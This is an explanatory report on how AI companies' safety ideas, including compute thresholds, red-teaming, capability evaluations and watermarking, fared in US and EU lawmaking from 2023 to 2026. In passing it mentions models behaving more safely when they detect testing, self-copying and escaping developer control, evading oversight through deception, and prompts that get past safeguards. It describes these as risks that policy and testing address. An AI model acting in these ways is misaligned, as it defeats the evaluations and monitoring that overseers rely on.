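# How AI developers' safety concepts fared in lawmaking, 2023 to 2026

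## The technical ideas and the kinds of rules they entered

Since 2023, governments have begun writing rules for the most capable AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of the technical vocabulary in those rules came from the companies that build the models and from researchers who work closely with them. Lawmakers adopted some ideas almost unchanged, scaled back others and rejected several.

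The models at issue are usually called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each law sets its own threshold. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on the developer of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short).

### The ideas

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to fit a very large body of data. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. Training compute is a running total, while the figures that chip makers advertise are speeds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written largely at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs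 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply or the law presumes a model to be risky. A 2023 American executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act set it at 10²⁵, which 10,000 A100 chips at full speed would reach in a little over five weeks. Heim and Koessler recommend using such a threshold only as an "initial filter". A weighbridge does a similar job when it picks out heavy lorries for inspection, since a lorry's weight is a reason to check its brakes but doesn't show whether they work.

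Lawmakers who use training compute as a measure must decide which stages of training to count. After the main run, known as pre-training, developers do post-training, such as fine-tuning the model on chosen examples or rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). The preamble to the AI Act counts both stages. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, because the measured relations between compute and performance covered only that stage, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and it was impractical to measure again every time another company adapted the model. They conceded that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Neither method counts inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions.

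Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. Testers of a language model write requests meant to get it to produce things its developer wants it to refuse, such as weapon instructions or somebody's private data, and report which requests worked. If they find nothing, the model may still be unsafe, because other testers or more time might have revealed flaws.

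A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. Asking the model what it can do reveals little, and a weak test can miss abilities that the model would show with better tools or prompting. Testers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation. If elicitation is poor, a low score is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can also distort results, because the model may behave more safely during a test than it otherwise would.

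Developers use such tests to set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. A safety framework is the written policy that sets out what the developer will do at each threshold. It matters for lawmakers that a company writing its own framework chooses the thresholds, judges whether they have been reached and decides whether to act.

A watermark is a hidden signal in AI output that a detector can recognise. One common method for text uses a secret key to favour certain words slightly at each step. Readers do not notice, but software with the key can detect that those words appear more often than they would by chance. Provenance metadata serves the same purpose. It is signed information, attached to a file, that records how the file was made. A screenshot of a labelled picture does not keep this information.

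### The instruments

How much any of these ideas matters to a company depends on the kind of document that contains it.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that companies make to a government, usually in negotiated wording. It carries no penalty of its own. The first American set dates from 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) counted 15 companies when Apple joined them. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives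 the reports. The accord is two pages long, has no enforcement clause and creates no regulatory requirement. President Trump described it as morally binding and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), compared it to a constitution.

A president can issue an executive order without Congress. The order directs federal agencies, but it reaches private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can rescind it. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers above its 10²⁶ threshold to notify the government and share their red-teaming results. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts.

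Trump's own Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much less demanding. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House finished the details of this arrangement in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Companies may therefore face more pressure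 than the arrangement's voluntary status suggests, but outsiders have little evidence to judge this while the details are unpublished.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and, in the American states, a governor signs. It binds the companies it covers, which risk fines or lawsuits if they break it, until the legislature amends it or a court strikes it down. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois went further by requiring independent outsiders to audit safety practices every year, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*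 (Edinger, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. The Illinois statute therefore requires large developers to undergo outside audits, which they also promised in the White House accord.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department set up a task force to do this in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so either the task force has to win in court or Congress has to legislate. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described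 a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws, but Congress had not enacted any such law by December.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies as law in every member state without national parliaments having to enact it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes regulations, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, delayed other parts of the Act. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

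The AI Act states its duties in broad terms, and two kinds of document fill in the detail. A code of practice is a voluntary EU document that developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, in a process that the Commission's AI Office organised. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. It is also voluntary, but a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must treat the company as compliant unless they can show otherwise.

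This difference matters in practice because the Commission presents its code as a tool comparable to a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, points out that only a standard brings the presumption. It also reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, so developers of the largest models have a code but no standard to rely on.

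These are the main instruments, chiefly American and European:

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Commitments by 15 companies to the White House | Voluntary commitment | No legal force; Apple joined in July 2024 |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Voluntary commitment | No legal force |
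| July 2024 | EU AI Act | EU regulation | In force since August 2024; last rules apply from August 2028 |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Bill | Never became law; the governor vetoed it |
| July 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose models | Code of practice | Open to developers; gives no presumption of conformity |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Statute | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
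| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Statute | Amended in March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws | Executive order | Task force dates from January 2026 |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | Testing is voluntary; framework still unpublished in mid-October |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Statute | Signed on 6 July 2026 |
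| July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI | EU regulation | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment | No legal force |
| October 2026 | Quality-management standard under the AI Act | Harmonised standard | Available; other standards still in preparation |

### Adopted, narrowed, rejected, overtaken

An idea counts as adopted when lawmakers write it into a rule with its main purpose intact. The AI Act adopted the compute threshold. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate it and reduce the risks.

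An idea counts as narrowed when a rule keeps it but reduces its reach or force. New York's law was narrowed in both ways. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue threshold of more than $500 million a year. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

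"Rejected" means that lawmakers considered an idea and refused it. Mandatory licensing is the clearest American example because Executive Order 14409 explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

A claim is "overtaken" if it was defensible when made but later technical change made it false or much weaker. Heim and Koessler's figure of about 1% for fine-tuning is a fair candidate, because it described the practice of 2024 and developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning after the main training run. "Adopted", "narrowed" and "rejected" describe what lawmakers did with an idea, so one idea can be both adopted and overtaken, as when a threshold stays in law long after the reasoning behind it has weakened.

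Legislators and presidents usually reject safety proposals for reasons other than the quality of the engineering, such as cost, a preference for another level of government to act, or having campaigned against regulation. The federal order against state AI laws objects to "50 discordant State ones", which is a complaint about who should regulate, not about the quality of capability tests. Similarly, Trump cancelled the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 as part of a general retreat from his predecessor's AI policy, but less than 17 months later his administration wanted to know what frontier models could do and was asking to examine them, on a voluntary basis, before their wider release.

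Enactment is equally poor evidence that an idea is right. The American order and the AI Act set thresholds ten times apart for what looks like a similar purpose. If both are meant to mark where severe risk begins, at least one is wrong, and their adoption doesn't show which. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold need not mark that point, since it only has to pick out the right models for a closer look, though they grant that a low one may catch too many models and a high one too few. Agreement between laws deserves the same caution. Cooley's lawyers found that most of New York's amendments bring its act into line with California's, so the resemblance reflects one legislature borrowing from another rather than two independent findings that the borrowed terms are sound.

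## 2023: safety concepts from AI companies become government policy

Governments began borrowing safety concepts from AI companies in 2023. On 16 May the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked a US Senate subcommittee to require tests and licences for powerful models. By 8 December the United States had an executive order that covered such models, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration about their risks, and EU negotiators had agreed on binding rules for the companies that build them. The same phrases recur across these documents, which shows where several of the rules came from.

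### The Senate hearing and a white paper

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three reforms in plain English. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Altman proposed creating a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", setting safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, and requiring independent audits. One evaluation he suggested would test whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

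Senator Jon Ossoff then asked how a law should define the models it covered. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, and said lawmakers would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred capability thresholds, which he called harder to write but more accurate, and suggested two: the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create new biological agents. He told another senator it would be "a great policy" to make clear when a picture is AI-generated. His testimony that morning included most of the ideas that lawmakers would take up that year.

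Some of what Altman proposed was already OpenAI's practice. He said the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release, with external red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests. This helps explain why he could be so specific when Kennedy pressed for detail. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one American regulators carry out for new drugs, and said the big companies' preferred plan boiled down to "Trust us." Montgomery opposed a new agency and argued that government should regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology, an argument that nearly defeated the EU's rules six months later. Altman himself grew less enthusiastic, and in May 2025 he was back in the Senate warning that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

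The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) developed similar ideas into a full proposal. Seven of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and an eighth, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, worked on it while a contractor for OpenAI.

| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield (also University of Toronto) |
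| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere | Sara Hooker |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Markus Anderljung (also Center for a New American Security), Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager (also University of California, Los Angeles) |
| Other think tanks and non-profits | Anton Korinek (Brookings Institution; also University of Virginia and Centre for the Governance of AI), Jess Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Tim Fist (Center for a New American Security), Duncan Cass-Beggs (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Ben Chang (Andrew W. Marshall Foundation), Divya Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project) |
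| Universities | Shahar Avin (Cambridge), Justin Bullock (Washington; also Convergence Analysis), Tantum Collins and Yonadav Shavit (Harvard), Noam Kolt (Toronto) |
| Akin Gump, a law firm | Alan Hayes, Kevin Wolf |

A note under the names warns that not every author endorsed every claim.

They gave three reasons for regulating models as well as their uses. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, because particular skills sometimes jump even though a model's overall performance improves smoothly with more compute. They acknowledged that other researchers dispute these jumps. Second, safeguards can fail after release, since users keep finding prompts that get around them. Third, models can spread beyond their developers' control. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights, the numbers that make it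 work, on several websites. If they are right, a regulator who looks only at how hospitals or police forces use AI will act too late.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first was standard-setting, in which experts from industry, universities and civil society would work out what safe development requires and keep revising the answer. The second was visibility for regulators through disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was compliance mechanisms, from voluntary certification to fines and, for the riskiest activities only, licences. They thought governments could begin work on standards and visibility immediately. Tougher enforcement, they argued, needed better tests and more expert regulators, and might lock in bad rules if it came too early.

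They acknowledged that the field lacked "a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods" and that their own definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulation. They also listed regulatory capture, the danger that industry expertise would tilt the rules in industry's favour, among the risks of their plan. For support they cited a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading labs should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release. The survey is good evidence of what people close to the field thought prudent, but very little evidence of whether the tests would find anything.

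### The White House commitments

On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A White House official called the commitments a "bridge" to where policy needed to go. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the company's vice president for global affairs said that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to a discussion about new laws.

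The companies' commitments, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), are most demanding on red-teaming. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming of every major release within scope, covering biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the effects of giving models tools; models that copy themselves; and bias and discrimination. They also promised to publish reports on their findings, share safety information with one another, and guard unreleased weights against theft. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share safety practices.

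Officials conceded that some companies already kept some of the promises, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, and most already did red-teaming in-house. The change was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. OpenAI had done that with GPT-4, so the commitment extended the more careful developers' practice to the rest.

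The watermarking promise differed from the others because it committed the companies to building something most of them did not yet have. They agreed to develop watermarks, provenance metadata or both for AI-generated sound and pictures, along with tools to check whether a given item came from their systems. OpenAI put a strip of coloured squares in the corner of images from its DALL-E 2 generator, but anyone could crop it off. Google DeepMind released SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI images, at the end of August, five weeks after the White House event. The commitment did not cover text, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, could not tell whether the reasons were technical or political. OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described publicly in late 2022 while working there. But paraphrasing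 can remove that kind of watermark, so the companies may have left text out simply from caution.

The scope clause weakened the promises a good deal. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to ones more powerful overall than any yet released, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. The red-teaming and watermarking promises therefore covered no product on sale on the day of the announcement. Ee and O'Brien found that nothing in the text connected red-team results to the decision to release, so a company could have found something alarming in testing, launched the model anyway and still kept the letter of the red-teaming commitment. The text also did not settle who would do the auditing or hold companies to their word, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out.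 The signatories themselves described safety evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October, a little over three months later. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, most of them on subjects such as jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Only a few pages of the order dealt with frontier models.

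Those pages closely match two of the building blocks from July. For standards, the order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. For visibility, it told the Commerce Department to make developers report what they were training or planning to train, who held the weights and how they protected them, and how the model did in red-team tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. The order's general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order contained no equivalent of the compliance block. It did not require developers to meet a safety standard or give any agency the power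 to stop a release.

The reporting duty also did not require companies to run tests. Until NIST's guidance was ready, they had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a list of dangers, so a developer that had run no tests would have had no results to send. The order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which could cover both a six-month programme and a few days of informal testing. NIST had the job of distinguishing between the two.

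The wording of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), draws on earlier documents. The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". The first part of the definition, about training on broad data with self-supervision, comes from Stanford academics, who coined "foundation model" in 2021. The part about danger is very close to *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues. The paper's examples include a model evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation"; the order has "through means of deception or obfuscation". Both lists begin with non-experts designing and synthesising weapons, and both include offensive hacking. The order dropped one of the paper's examples, personalised disinformation. For the tests that companies had to report, the drafters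 took the first four topics from the July commitments, in the same sequence, and left out bias.

Most of the order's vocabulary on dangerous models appears in two documents that had company staff among their authors or signatories. The overlap can't prove that the order's drafters borrowed from the companies, because the two groups may have talked to the same advisers or read the same earlier papers.

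The order's definition of watermarking included text, which the companies had left out, but the order did not require companies to watermark anything. Instead, it mostly directed the Commerce Department to study labelling methods and agencies to prepare guidance for marking their own official content.

There was little time to see whether these policies worked. NIST released a first draft of its guidance on misuse of these models in July 2024. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 and within days told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025).

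### Bletchley and the AI Act

Two days after Biden signed his executive order, the British government opened a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. The resulting declaration had no legal force, but 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it, as did the EU. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, combining the July paper's phrasing with the White House's scope clause. It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and gave frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing.

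The Bletchley summit added the idea that governments should do some of the testing. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral that public bodies should be able to test new models before and after release. Until then, companies had generally chosen and paid the experts who did "external" red-teaming. But the arrangement was voluntary, and the institutes had only just started hiring.

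The EU had started on its law much earlier, with a Commission proposal in April 2021 that sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring or policing, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model fits badly into that scheme because its developer cannot list what people will do with it. National governments tried to address this in their negotiating position of December 2022, mainly by leaving the details for later. ChatGPT was already out by then, and in May 2023, about a week before Altman testified, two committees of the European Parliament backed a draft of the law, as DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* noted. The full Parliament adopted its position in June, under which developers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks, document their models and summarise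 the copyrighted material used in training.

By October, negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were converging on tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to the whole approach. They argued in a joint paper that the law should regulate applications of AI, where the risks lay, and not the technology itself. IBM had made the same argument in May. The three governments opposed untested norms and wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. France and Germany were also thinking of Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which they hoped could compete with American companies but which might find compliance harder to afford. The Parliament refused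 to give up binding rules, and for some weeks it seemed the Act might fail.

Negotiators settled on a two-tier compromise late on 8 December, after about three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data, with lighter treatment for open-source models. Developers of systemic-risk models must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The 10²⁵ threshold separates the tiers, and no European company was then known to have trained a model that large. The three governments had to accept binding rules on models themselves. In return, the law leaves much of the detail to codes of practice that developers help to write, and the companies these governments were worried about began in the lower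 tier.

When the full text appeared in 2024, its preamble listed the dangers that "international approaches" had identified. Much of the list repeats the White House commitments with light edits.

| Danger | White House commitments, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | AI Act, preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "lowering the barrier to entry", for biological weapons | "barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development" |
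| Hacking | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
| Use of tools | "the capacity to control physical systems" | "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events" | "the capacity to control physical systems" |
| Self-copying | "make copies of themselves" | "self-replication or propagation" | "making copies of themselves" |
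| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | Not in the list of tests to report | "harmful bias and discrimination" |

Within about a year, the topics that seven American companies had voluntarily agreed to cover in their testing had become part of the EU's description of systemic risk.

### The evidence in December 2023

Less than seven months passed between Altman's testimony and the Brussels deal, too little time to see how most of these ideas worked in practice. Red-teaming had the best record. Developers had used it to fix real flaws in their products, but they had no agreed method and could not tell how much a given exercise had missed. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that you have to put a model in front of a million people before you discover some of what it can do. If Amodei was right, even careful tests before release will always miss things.

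The other ideas were less tested. Dangerous-capability evaluations were mostly one-off exercises that different teams designed in different ways. Researchers had measured how compute relates to general performance but not to harm, and no publicly known model had yet crossed the American threshold. SynthID was about three months old and worked only on output from Google's own image and music models. Under the Bletchley arrangement, government testers had yet to examine a frontier model before its release.

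Anderljung and colleagues made a reasonable case for regulating before the best rules were known, because regulatory systems take years to build while AI advances in months. Reporting duties are the easiest to defend, since they cost a large developer little and produce evidence that regulators lack. The American order mostly kept to measures that this argument supports. The AI Act went beyond them to binding duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers whose evaluations fall short of a standard that no one had yet written.

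France, Germany and Italy were right that the norms were untested, whatever their commercial motives. But their alternative, a code of conduct, had much the same weakness, because it would have had to draw on the same red-teaming and evaluations, only without penalties. The negotiators responded by setting the rules for general-purpose AI to apply a year after the Act entered into force. This gave the EU about twenty months from the political agreement to work out what an adequate evaluation was.

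## Compute thresholds, 2023 to 2024: where the numbers came from

The American order and the AI Act both used training compute to decide which developers owed the extra duties. By mid-2023, researchers had published a serious argument for using compute, but much less on why the threshold should be 10²⁶ operations, as in the order, or 10²⁵, as in the Act.

### From compute to risk

The argument for compute thresholds is that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability may bring more risk. Only the relation between compute and error has been measured well.

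A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its error on each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.3. Test loss is the average over text the model did not see in training.

Researchers who trained many models at different scales found that test loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as compute rises. In the simplest version, loss = k × C⁻ᵃ, where C is training compute and k and a are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if a were 0.05. Developers can therefore forecast the loss of a large run from a series of smaller ones.

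Users care about how well a model performs particular tasks. In an appendix on scaling laws, Anderljung and colleagues call loss an unreliable predictor of that performance. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although still larger models reversed some of those results. Some researchers attribute sudden jumps in particular skills to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. Steady improvement in its accuracy on each step, from 50% to 80% to 95%, then looks like a sudden jump in skill because its score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

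Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict the result people care about. This reply is strong enough for regulation because, whether the jumps are real or an artefact of scoring, regulators cannot tell from a loss curve when a model will become able to help someone build a weapon.

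The step from capability to risk has the least evidence behind it. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be riskier. People can do more damage by misusing them, and more people will rely on them, which raises the stakes when they fail. But more capable models are also more accurate and harder to trick, and Heim and Koessler say there is no data showing which effect is larger. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many malicious people want to use it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures, so the same model could be dangerous one year and manageable a few years later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as an even more distant one.

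### Chips and money

At its rated speed, one A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes roughly 53,000 chip-weeks. A run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ takes 530,000 chip-weeks, or about a year on 10,000 chips. Real runs take longer because chips seldom sustain their rated speed.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published by the non-profit The Future Society as the final EU talks approached, estimated how many companies had trained models at each scale and how much a developer would have to invest to do so. The chip-weeks in this table come from the A100 arithmetic.

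| Training compute | A100 chip-weeks at full speed | Company models between this line and the next, late 2023 | Developers | Investment per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 5,300 | 8 | Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI | €61 million |
| 10²⁵ | 53,000 | 2 | OpenAI and, unconfirmed, Inflection | €234 million |
| 10²⁶ | 530,000 | 0 | None | €2 billion |

Other cost estimates are far lower than The Future Society's, mainly because The Future Society included buying the hardware and paying a large staff for a year. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ run. They used a rental price that they call rather optimistic, and they left out staff and all computing outside the final run. Anderljung and colleagues thought a 10²⁶ run would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone.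 The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of official questions and answers, gives a cost of tens of millions of euros for a 10²⁵ run.

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that the thresholds spare small developers, since a company that can afford a training run above the line can presumably afford the paperwork too. This protection weakens over time because a fixed threshold gradually comes within reach of smaller companies. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

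The American order also required reports on computing clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this figure alongside the thresholds for models. A cluster at that limit would match about 320,000 A100 chips and could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

### Why 10²⁶

The number 10²⁶ appears in another appendix by Anderljung and colleagues, where they look for a legal definition of frontier AI. They concede that no rigorous method could show in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities, and that they therefore have no "definite recommendation". One option they list is to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10²⁶ operations, as potentially dangerous. They also suggest that regulators might exempt every model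 below that number, so that universities and small companies would know the rules did not apply to them.

Their evidence doesn't support 10²⁶ as either the limit for an exemption or the point where danger begins. They did not think any general-purpose model that existed then was dangerous enough to need their regime, which is a fair reason to exempt models of that size. But The Future Society estimated GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so an exemption up to 10²⁶ would also cover models with almost five times GPT-4's compute, which nobody had tested. Nothing in the appendix suggests that danger begins at 10²⁶ rather than at three times or a third of that. The number is a round power of ten somewhat above the largest models of the day.

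The appendix discusses the weaknesses of a compute threshold more carefully than its level. Better algorithms make the same compute more productive, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as new models did better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. They also recognized that someone could take a model released just below the threshold and train it past that point. To address this, they proposed light conditions on the open release of models within one or two powers of ten of the threshold.

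Three months later the American order adopted 10²⁶ without the formula. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and it applied 10²⁶ until the department had defined them. The drafters may well have taken the number from the paper, since the order's description of dangerous models also follows the paper's wording closely, though a match on a round number is weak evidence by itself. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification in the order for choosing 10²⁶ over a larger or smaller number.

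### Why 10²⁵

Compute entered the Brussels negotiations late. According to The Future Society, the thresholds under discussion ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, a range so wide that the participants probably had different purposes in mind. A university laboratory could do 10²¹ operations in little more than a week with five A100 chips, while the highest threshold would have exempted every known model. By 7 December 2023, the day before the deal, a compromise document had set the threshold at 10²⁵, according to press reports cited in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

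After the deal, Commission officials told journalists that 10²⁵ captures the most advanced models and called it an initial threshold, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They added that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would cover GPT-4 or Gemini, Google's newest model. If so, the negotiators chose a threshold meant to capture the leading models without checking which ones it would cover. The American figure may also have influenced the negotiations. Hooker thinks the US order probably affected the European debate, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on its "signaling power".

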